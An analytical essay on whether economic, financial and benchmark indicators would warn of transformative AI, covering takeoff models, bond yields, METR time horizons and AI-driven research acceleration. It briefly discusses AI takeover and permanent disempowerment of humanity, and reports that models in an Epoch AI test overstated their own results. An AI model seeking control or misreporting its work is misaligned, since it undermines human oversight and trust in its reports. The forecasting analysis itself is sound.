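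Bottlenecks that slow economic growth are reassuring only about routes to decisive effects that need the same scarce resources. A military takeover that relied on robot soldiers would need factories, as growth would, and people would see them being built, but persuading a government to drop a safety rule would not require any factories. If a shortage of factories delayed growth by ten years without delaying political manipulation, it would make growth a worse warning of manipulation.

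### AI that improves AI

AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do the research and engineering that produces better AI, hardly depends on diffusion. A hospital that buys an AI system has to change its procedures, train its staff and wait for proof of safety. An AI company can give a new model to its own researchers on the day it finishes training. They know how it works, they need no regulator's permission, and a failed experiment usually wastes only time and computing power. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of help from AI.

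Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all of a company's research, and that each doubling in the efficiency of its software lets the same chips do twice as much research. Let *d* be how many times more research each doubling takes than the one before. Then

time for next doubling = time for last doubling × *d* / 2

After a doubling that took 12 months, the next two take nine months and just under seven if *d* is 1.5. If *d* is 3, they take 18 and 27 months, and the loop keeps slowing. In the first case, the total time never exceeds 48 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, that means infinitely good software within four years, so some other limit would have to stop the growth first.

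*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* illustrates the scale that proponents of such an explosion have in mind. In its scenario, a company goes from 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, to 30 million superintelligent AIs, each thinking 120 times as fast. The paper describes its model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and expresses little confidence in the specific numbers.

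### From 20 per cent of tasks to all of them

*What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) is the best-known attempt to model the whole process. Davidson asks how long it will take to go from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. AI could "readily" automate a task if firms would find doing so profitable and could make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson weights tasks by what people earned doing them in 2020.

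The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computing used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of the software:

effective compute = software quality × computing per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that training AI that can do every cognitive task takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI that can do 20 per cent of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. In a simple version of the model, human effort alone increases effective compute by about half an order of magnitude a year, so an increase of 10,000 times, or four orders of magnitude, takes 4 / 0.5 = 8 years.

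The full model adds obstacles that the simple one leaves out, and then lets AI help with research on software and chips:

| Version of the model | Years from 20 to 100 per cent |
|---|---|
| Simple version, no help from AI | 8 |
| Full version, no help from AI | 12 |
| Full version, with help from AI | 5 |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | 3 |

AI's help cuts the time from 12 years to five. The median across simulations is lower still, at three years, partly because Davidson allows for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of simulations range from 0.8 to 12.5 years. After adjusting for what the model omits, Davidson keeps the same median but widens that range to between 0.3 and 20 years.

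He thinks that by the end of this period AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it were trying to. The start of the period would be visible in GDP if firms used AI wherever it was profitable, because automating 20 per cent of cognitive work would be worth about $10 trillion a year. But the model leaves out the lag between developing AI and deploying it. If firms took five years to widely adopt a system that could automate 20 per cent of cognitive work, and one that could automate all of it arrived after three, the weaker system would show up in the growth figures two years after the stronger one was developed.

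These estimates date from 2023, before the "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering. *Takeoff speeds update* revisited the model after OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek released such systems. Newer data can correct the model's inputs, but its basic method, which estimates how much computing human-level AI would need partly from comparisons with the brain, has a mixed record. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces this method to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted human-level AI by 2010 and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 version gave 2050, and Davidson's gave 2043. The computing estimate also affects the predicted interval from 20 to 100 per cent, because in Davidson's model AI that is easier to build also arrives more suddenly.

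### Could a shortage of computing power stop the loop?

Some critics, including Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, expect computing power to hold the loop back. AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as thought. This is the weak-links argument again, with experiments as the weak link. Suppose software efficiency doubles every 12 months, of which researchers spend seven thinking and writing code and five waiting for experiments. If AI did the thinking and coding instantly, a doubling would take five months. But if each further doubling needed 1.5 times as many experiments as the last, on the same chips, the next would take 7.5 months and the one after that more than 11.

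Better software may loosen the limit, because it lets the same chips run more experiments. If it doubled the number of experiments, the next doubling would take 3.75 months instead of 7.5, and the loop would speed up again. How much software helps depends largely on whether small experiments predict what happens in very large models. If they do, a company can test thousands of ideas using little compute for each. But if important ideas work only at full scale, each test takes about as much compute as training a leading model, and better software does little to change that.

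Davidson also expects chip supply to be the main limit on how many AIs anyone can run. A loop that had to wait for new chip factories and power stations would take years and show up in investment figures, but one that ran on existing chips might leave almost no economic trace outside the company.

### Attackers do not have to reorganise

As Narayanan and Kapoor accept, slow diffusion does not protect against misuse, because attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they argued that misuse risk depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can absorb attacks.

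They would therefore prioritize funding for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, over restrictions on which models companies can release. Restrictions on nuclear weapons were at least partly enforceable because the weapons need enriched uranium. AI has no such physical bottleneck, the techniques are well known, and freely downloadable models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If restrictions delay access by only a few months, defenders need to be ready by the end of that time.

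Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software security. For years, automated tools that anyone can download have found software flaws on a scale that no person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that earlier transitions were painful. When computer worms and viruses were new, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

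Defenses against biological weapons would concentrate on the steps that AI cannot do for an attacker, such as obtaining materials and equipment and learning laboratory skills that nobody has written down. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen orders more carefully, which would help whether or not the attacker had used AI.

But resilience also has to diffuse. Kapoor and Narayanan name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended, and these are among the slowest organisations to adopt new technology. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, criminals get an equivalent model six months later, and the average hospital takes two years from the first model's release to fix its systems. That hospital is exposed for 18 months. Slower diffusion among defenders prolongs the exposure, so Kapoor and Narayanan's case for a slow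 economic transformation is also a reason to worry more about misuse.

They acknowledge that resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which the US government is not known for managing well, while restricting a few companies may take only a presidential order. Resilience also works best against harms that people can repair. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, but recovery planning would not undo a permanent loss of control over AI.

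### Effects that GDP would not record

AI could transform mathematics without visibly affecting GDP. Mathematicians rarely sell their proofs, so if AI solved a series of famous problems, the national accounts would record little beyond the spending on salaries and computing.

But rapid progress in mathematics would be weak evidence about other fields. A small team can do the work, a computer can check it, and a wrong proof harms nobody. Mathematicians also need no factory, patients or licence. Mathematics lacks most of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, so they too should expect AI to move fastest there. The results would not be decisive in Kokotajlo's sense either, because people would not lose power because of them.

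Cryptography is closer to that kind of danger, because banks, governments and ordinary websites rely on it to keep information secret. Suppose an AI company used its newest model to find a serious flaw in a widely used encryption method and kept the finding to itself.

The company would then know something important enough to alarm an intelligence agency while productivity figures looked ordinary. This would be a mild version of Kokotajlo's case of technology kept from sale. Surveys of business adoption would not reveal the flaw, so officials might not learn of it unless the company told the government.

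The flaw might not stay secret, since a rival company or a foreign government could find it too. Every bank, browser and government department that relied on the method would have to install a replacement, and an attacker could start with whichever was slowest to do so.

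## Can financial markets give earlier warning?

Financial prices can move years before productivity does, because investors buy assets for what they will pay in the future, while GDP measures what people have already produced. Prices also change every day and aren't revised afterwards. If enough investors came to expect transformative AI within ten years, interest rates on long-term government bonds should change at once, even if no firm had yet reorganised its work.

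### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save today, so borrowers have to offer them more interest. Economists work out how much more by finding the rate that would make it just worthwhile to save one more pound.

An extra pound next year is worth less than a pound today for two reasons. People are impatient, which takes off a small percentage, *ρ*. And if their income has grown by *g*, they need the pound less. How much less depends on a preference parameter, *θ*. When *θ* is 1, a person who is twice as rich values an extra pound half as much. Saving is just worthwhile when the interest makes up for both:

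1 + *r* = (1 + *ρ*)(1 + *g*)^*θ*

Here *r* is the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting expected inflation. A close approximation is

*r* = *ρ* + *θg*

If impatience is 1 per cent and *θ* is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent gives a real rate of 3 per cent, and expected growth of 30 per cent gives 31 per cent. Economists usually set *θ* between 0.5 and 5, which would put the real rate at 30 per cent growth between 16 and 151 per cent. The formula is therefore a much better guide to the direction of the change than to its size.

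*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed using this relation to forecast AI. It added that expected catastrophe should raise rates too, because people who think they may die soon also have less reason to save. In the formula, a 1 per cent yearly chance of extinction works like an extra percentage point of impatience. A rise in real interest rates would then warn of either outcome, but would not show which one people expected.

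Investors would rarely be certain, so the realistic rise is much smaller. Suppose growth will either stay at 2 per cent or jump to 30 per cent five years from now. The table shows the real yield, or yearly return, on a ten-year bond that pays out only at the end.

| Chance of the jump | Ten-year real yield |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 3.8 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 5.6 per cent |
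| 50 per cent | 7.7 per cent |
| Certain | 17.0 per cent |

A 10 per cent chance of a jump adds only 0.8 points, less than a simple average would give, because people value the bond's fixed payment far more if they have not become rich. A jump in year 11 would not affect this bond.

### Do rates follow expected growth?

Financial markets seem to give earlier warning of changes in growth within the ordinary range. Chow and colleagues measured real interest rates mainly from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices. They found that higher real rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada tended to precede faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Using forecasts for 89 countries, they also found that real rates rose when forecasters raised their expectations of growth.

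None of this evidence covers growth anywhere near 30 per cent. The main regressions even excluded cases where a ten-year growth forecast had changed by more than half a percentage point between surveys, although the results mostly held when those cases were included. Inflation-linked bonds are also fairly new, so each country has few separate 20-year periods to compare.

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument in January 2023, long-term real rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) counted the same low rates as evidence that investors did not expect transformative AGI.

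Markets could be wrong about this for a long time, because betting on higher interest rates is difficult. An investor who expects rates to rise sharply can borrow long-term bonds and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less. If the real yield in the example rose from 3 to 17 per cent, the bond would lose three-quarters of its value. But the investor can enjoy the profit only if other people change their minds before the transformation. A profit that arrives with the transformation is of little use, because by then the investor will be either rich anyway or dead. While the investor waits, the bet may lose money every year. So a few well-informed investors who expect the transformation might barely move prices.

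Chow and colleagues also accept some exceptions to the rule itself. AI might create new products so desirable that people still value extra money highly when they are rich. It might also make the future more uncertain. A worker who cannot tell whether AI will double her income or take her job may save more, which pushes rates down.

### Yields have fallen when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bond yields around each of 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. A simple reading of the formula predicts the opposite, that impressive releases would raise yields.

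They then classified the releases using Metaculus, a forecasting website. A release counted as good news about progress if Metaculus users' median date for general AI moved earlier around it. Yields fell clearly only around the good-news releases. The pattern held when they dropped up to three releases or controlled for other economic news.

In a standard model, the market response to the average release implies that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or unlimited abundance) by 0.098 percentage points. If the growth effects of all 30 releases added up, investors would have cut their forecast of annual growth by nearly 1.5 percentage points, which is hard to believe because they were investing heavily in AI at the time.

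Yields could also fall for other reasons while expected growth rises. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AI that automates most labour raises growth from 2 to 11 per cent, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in such models the gains go to people who own risky assets, while the households that determine the price of safe bonds expect to consume less. In *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates?*, PIMCO, a large bond investor, likewise expects AI to increase precautionary saving. Faster growth could also improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

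*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell after companies released models whose weights they kept private, but rose after releases of models that anyone could download. Any explanation of how yields respond to AI releases also has to account for this difference.

Rates are hard to use as a warning because nobody knows which way they should move. Just establishing that the effect exists took 30 releases and three years of data, so market signals also come with a recognition lag.

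### Why did American yields rise in 2026?

The yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 5.34 per cent at the start of October 2026, its highest since 2002, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). It later fell below 5 per cent but was back above it by 1 December, according to *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%* (Once, 2026). *Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) showed in September that most of the rise since February came from real yields, where expectations of transformative AI ought to appear, rather than from inflation.

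Bond yields also respond to government borrowing and monetary policy. Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) lists several causes of higher yields, including an American budget deficit of about 6 per cent of GDP and the end of bond-buying by central banks. Expected increases in the Federal Reserve's interest rate pushed yields up again in late November, according to Dow Jones' *U.S. Treasury, European Bond Yields Rise* (2026). Higher central bank rates usually slow growth for a year or two, so a rise in yields from this cause could precede a slowdown rather than a boom.

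AI companies have also been borrowing heavily. By mid-August 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds that year, against $108 billion in all of 2025. Lenders who buy these bonds have less money for government debt. The ASEAN+3 Macroeconomic Research Office (AMRO), which monitors East Asian economies, studied 14 bond issues by five technology companies. Newsroom America's *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds* (2026) reports that the ten-year Treasury yield rose by 0.038 percentage points more on announcement days than on other days. If all 14 rises had lasted, they would have added about half a percentage point, but other research suggests they faded quickly.

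Jacob Manoukian, a strategist at JPMorgan, suggested in August that investors might be anticipating higher productivity, as Yasmin (2026) reported in *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*. Strategists at the Dutch bank ING estimated that AI caused about a fifth of the rise in long-term yields, and that expected productivity accounted for about 70 per cent of AI's share, according to The News International. Expected productivity would then explain 14 per cent of the total rise, or 0.14 percentage points for each point that yields rose. In the earlier example, a 2 per cent chance of explosive growth would have the same effect.

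Robin Brooks, an economist who blames the deficit, treated a fall in AI shares in early November as a test. Brooks (2026) argued in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that if AI had been pushing up long-term yields, they should have dropped when investors lost confidence in it. The ten-year yield that markets expect ten years from now did not drop. But Yardeni (2026) reported in *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* that the 30-year yield fell by 0.10 percentage points in a day during an AI scare in October, even though two inflation reports were worse than expected. A few days of trading cannot settle the argument, and shares can fall without AI companies borrowing any less.

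Real yields were about 2.9 per cent in October, compared with a peak of 4 per cent during the dot-com boom. Yields this low suggest that investors do not share Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, do not expect explosive growth to follow within five years, or do not behave as the formula predicts.

### Share prices, revenue and investment

Transformative AI could raise or lower share prices in general. Suppose a company's dividends grow as fast as the economy and carry no risk. Its shares are then worth

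price = yearly dividend / (*r* − *g*)

If *θ* is 1, *r* − *g* is 1 per cent whether growth is 2 or 30 per cent, so shares cost 100 times the dividend in both cases. If *θ* is 2, raising growth from 2 to 30 per cent cuts their price from 33 times the dividend to about 3, because interest rates rise by more than dividend growth does. Fear of catastrophe would also lower share prices.

Shares in AI companies should do better than most if investors expect those companies to collect much of the gain. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its shares fell below their offer price within a week, but by 4 December they were about 45 per cent above it, valuing the company at about $2.2 trillion. At 25 times profits, Anthropic would need to earn $88 billion a year to justify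 that price, which is less than 0.1 per cent of world output. Investors need only expect one very successful company to pay that much. If they were sure it would earn 1 per cent of world output, the same multiple would make it worth $25 trillion.

Revenue measures what customers pay for AI now, so it is less speculative than a share price but also less forward-looking. Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026) put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly unchanged in two months. If revenue doubled every year, it would take a little over four years to reach 1 per cent of today's world output. Steady doubling on that scale would be difficult to explain without very wide use of AI. A two-month pause means little, partly because the figures depend on accounting. The $70 billion that newspapers reported in September turned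 out to count sales through partners in full.

Investment comes earlier, since companies have to build a data centre before anyone can use it. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of up to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, but the increase shows that executives expect much more demand. Rivalry may also drive the spending, since a company that fears losing its market to a competitor may build even if it thinks the industry is building too much.

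If transformation were near, all of these figures would probably keep rising, but they could also fall for reasons unrelated to AI's abilities. On 5 November the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell by 5.5 per cent and closed about 12 per cent below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters attributed the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. It would have been a mistake to read the fall as evidence that AI had stopped improving.

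### Gas lamps, railways and the dot-com boom

Investors noticed electricity early. In October 1878, shares in gas companies fell in London and New York when Edison announced that he could make electric light practical for homes, though he did not yet have a lamp that lasted. Gas companies survived by selling better lamps and then gas for cooking and heating. A boom in electric-light shares followed in London in 1882, and most of the new companies soon failed. American manufacturing productivity surged 41 years after Edison's announcement.

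British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. People who bought at the peak lost most of their money even though they were right about the technology. Railways made their largest contribution to British productivity growth over the next 20 years.

The first market signal about computers may have been a crash. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) note that the value of American shares fell from more than 100 per cent of GDP in 1972 to 45 per cent in 1974, and stayed near that level for a decade. They argue that investors had realised computers would favour new firms over old ones, and that the market fell because the new firms did not yet exist or had not sold shares to the public. The usual explanation is the oil crisis of 1973, but Hobijn and Jovanovic reply that energy-intensive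 industries did not lose the most value. If they are right, the warning came about 20 years before the productivity surge, but hardly anyone could have recognised it.

The 1990s are the strongest argument for watching the stock market. Investors were several years ahead of professional forecasters, who barely changed their estimates of productivity growth until 1999 and 2000. The Nasdaq nearly tripled between the end of 1994 and the end of 1998. But it more than doubled again by March 2000 and then fell by 78 per cent, although productivity kept growing quickly until the mid-2000s. Investors also misjudged the winners. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, was briefly the world's most valuable company in 2000, and Google did not go public until 2004.

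### How often would a market alarm be wrong?

Suppose a government raises an alarm whenever the ten-year real yield rises by more than 1 percentage point in a calendar year. Between 1999 and 2025, this would have happened in 2013 and 2022. In 2013 the Federal Reserve signalled that it would buy fewer bonds, and in 2022 it was fighting inflation. Neither rise had much to do with AI. The 2022 rise was about 2.5 points, which in the earlier example would imply a nearly 30 per cent chance of explosive growth.

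Two false alarms in 27 years is a rate of about 7 per cent a year, which implies roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm over five years. The rate of missed alarms is much harder to estimate because it depends on how investors would behave before a transformation. The table assumes one year of watching and, as in the previous example of calm figures, 100 worlds, with transformation near in 30 of them.

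| Chance of an alarm if transformation is near | Correct alarms | False alarms | Missed transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 per cent | 3 | 5 | 27 |

In the top row, three alarms in four are correct, which would justify at least some preparation. The bottom row is closer to what would happen if AI lowers safe interest rates, as it does in Maresca's model. Most alarms would then be false, and the government would miss nine transformations in ten. In both rows, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that no transformation is coming, since even in the top row half of all transformations arrive without one.

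A government could lower the threshold to catch more cases, but ordinary changes in deficits and monetary policy would then cause more false alarms. No threshold would help with an AI system that its developer kept secret, because investors cannot react to a system they don't know about.

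## Which measures of AI's abilities and use would move first?

A useful indicator would move early, respond to AI and little else, be visible outside AI companies, and be hard to manipulate. National productivity is public and hard to manipulate, but it moves late and responds to recessions. Long-term interest rates may move early, but government borrowing also affects them.

Few measures pass all four tests. Because ability comes before use, the earliest signs appear inside AI companies, which largely decide what outsiders can see.

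### How long a task can AI complete?

Researchers can test a model as soon as they get access to it, so measures of ability should move before measures of use. The best known is the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that a model can complete half the time. METR, where they worked, gives people and models the same tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve. In simplified form,

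chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*k*)

Here *t* is how long a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 12 hours and *k* is 1, the model succeeds at half of 12-hour tasks and 80 per cent of three-hour ones, but it reaches 99 per cent only on tasks of about seven minutes or less. A firm that cannot easily check the results cares most about the seven-minute figure, which is one reason a model can have a long time horizon well before it is widely used.

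According to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), AI's time horizon on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, called the January forecast much too conservative.

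The estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent range from 5.3 to 66 hours. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, the range covers more than a year of progress.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis to allow for errors in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people METR timed on harder tasks were more skilled than those it timed on easier ones, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check this.

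A steady doubling time in the length of tasks AI can complete does not mean that its ability is growing steadily. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute tasks were nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

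### Why can benchmark scores mislead?

A benchmark stops being informative when the best models solve nearly all of it. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives the example of SWE-Bench, a set of software problems on which Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9 per cent. Some questions in any benchmark are faulty, so the last few points a top model misses may reflect only those faults.

The Epoch Capabilities Index reduces this problem by merging many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and a model's expected score depends on the gap between them. Two models that both score 98 per cent on an old benchmark may score 30 and 50 per cent on a newer one, and their index scores can then differ. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174, five points above the previous record.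 The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year, so a five-point gain would normally take about four months.

Combining benchmarks into an index does not help if they all leave out the same things. Most have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check, and companies can train models on similar problems. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

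METR has started to include tasks that require judgement. In one of them, models had to design evaluations for METR to use. METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data on how employees at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence.

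A benchmark that runs ahead of real work could give useful warning if it runs ahead by a predictable amount. If ordinary offices always started using AI for a task two years after it mastered that task in tests, the tests would give two years' notice. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, so people who rely on past experience may expect the effects too soon. Benchmarks easily move early enough, are specific to AI, and can be run by anyone on released models, but they do much worse on resistance to gaming.

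### What share of paid projects can AI do?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and game design. Each project comes with the client's brief, any files the client supplied, and the work that a professional delivered. An agent gets the brief and files, and human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. Most of the projects are kept private so that companies cannot train models on them.

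The best agent succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the 240 projects in October 2025. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had succeeded at 41.3 per cent, compared with about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The standard error of Fable 5.2's score is about 3 points, so chance cannot explain its 20-point lead.

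The index helps to show when using AI starts to pay. A client who tries AI first, and hires a freelancer only if it fails, can expect to pay

expected cost = *a* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

where *a* is the cost of running the AI and checking its work, *p* is its chance of success and *f* is the freelancer's fee. Trying AI first saves money if *p* is greater than *a* / *f*. With a fee of $600 and $120 for the AI and the checking, the break-even point is 20 per cent. This client would lose $105 per project at a success rate of 2.5 per cent and save about $128 at 41.3 per cent. Clients whose projects are expensive and easy to check would have reached the break-even point sooner.

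The index rose later than the software benchmarks. Around the time the best agent could complete only one freelance project in 40, the best model could complete half of five-hour software tasks. The index is harder to game than most benchmarks because people judge the finished product and most projects are secret. However, it leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, so even a score of 100 per cent would not mean that AI could do a freelancer's whole job.

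The index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in 13 months, so an observer waiting for it to leave the bottom of its scale would have had little warning. It may be more useful now than in 2025, because it can register both faster and slower progress.

### How much faster is research at Anthropic?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, describes the AI R&D automation threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI.

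METR measured this speed-up during 11 weeks of work inside Anthropic, using about 15 staff interviews and internal data on models, staffing and computing power (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it.

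Other analyses of the benchmarks give 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

A single very good model can also make progress appear to accelerate. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph and found that the data fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic developed its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. Jumps like this are a likely source of false alarms. Another year of data should distinguish a jump from a faster trend, because only a faster trend would keep increasing the lead over the old trend every month.

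Cotra argues that doubling the overall rate of progress requires a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Progress comes partly from better software and partly from more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of it and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast:

0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

Better software in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra allows for software progress speeding up two to three times, which would take four to nine times the labour. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra roughly estimates that a tenfold speed-up in labour is needed today.

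The answer depends heavily on how much labour matters. If it counted for a third instead of a half, the same software speed-up would take 8 to 27 times as much labour. Anthropic's staff informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is close to Cotra's estimate but only weakly supports it. METR's (2026) review of the research section of Anthropic's February risk report found that a staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was small, the wording and answer options were poor, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

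Counting code has a similar weakness. Kwa, who helped introduce the time horizon, has analysed what a large rise in Anthropic's code output implies about its research. By the weak-links argument, if half of a researcher's work is coding, even instant coding can at most double their useful output. When code output grows much more than that, much of the extra code is probably less valuable, such as code for testing ideas that nobody would have bothered to try before.

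Experiments could replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5, the newer model, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot covered a single task with an easily measured result and did not include people working without AI. But researchers outside an AI company can repeat the experiment with every new model, and random assignment makes it much harder to game than a survey.

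### How much research can agents do alone?

Agents at OpenAI completed 23 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them without help in March 2026, and 46 per cent by October (OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, 2026). Success varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing the complex code that runs finished models (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026).

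The average success rate can mislead because researchers choose which tasks to give agents. As researchers come to trust agents, they may assign harder work, and the rate could stall even though the agents are improving. A company that wanted to look cautious could also change which tasks it counts. A fixed set of tasks would avoid both problems, but researchers would eventually stop doing those tasks.

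OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), says that its staff increasingly use agents for technical help and monitoring as well as code, but that high-level planning still makes up very little of what agents produce. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August. OpenAI notes that it also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not be the only cause.

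Epoch AI tested the inventive part of research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

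*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, objects that most tests of AI research cover only narrow tasks with checkable answers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results.

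Research at Anthropic can be going twice as fast even though agents fail these tests. AI seems to have taken over much of the work of carrying out research, while people still choose the questions and supply most of the important ideas. METR found much the same at Anthropic. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw "signs of life". METR also had data on unreleased models, which may be better than the ones Epoch AI tested.

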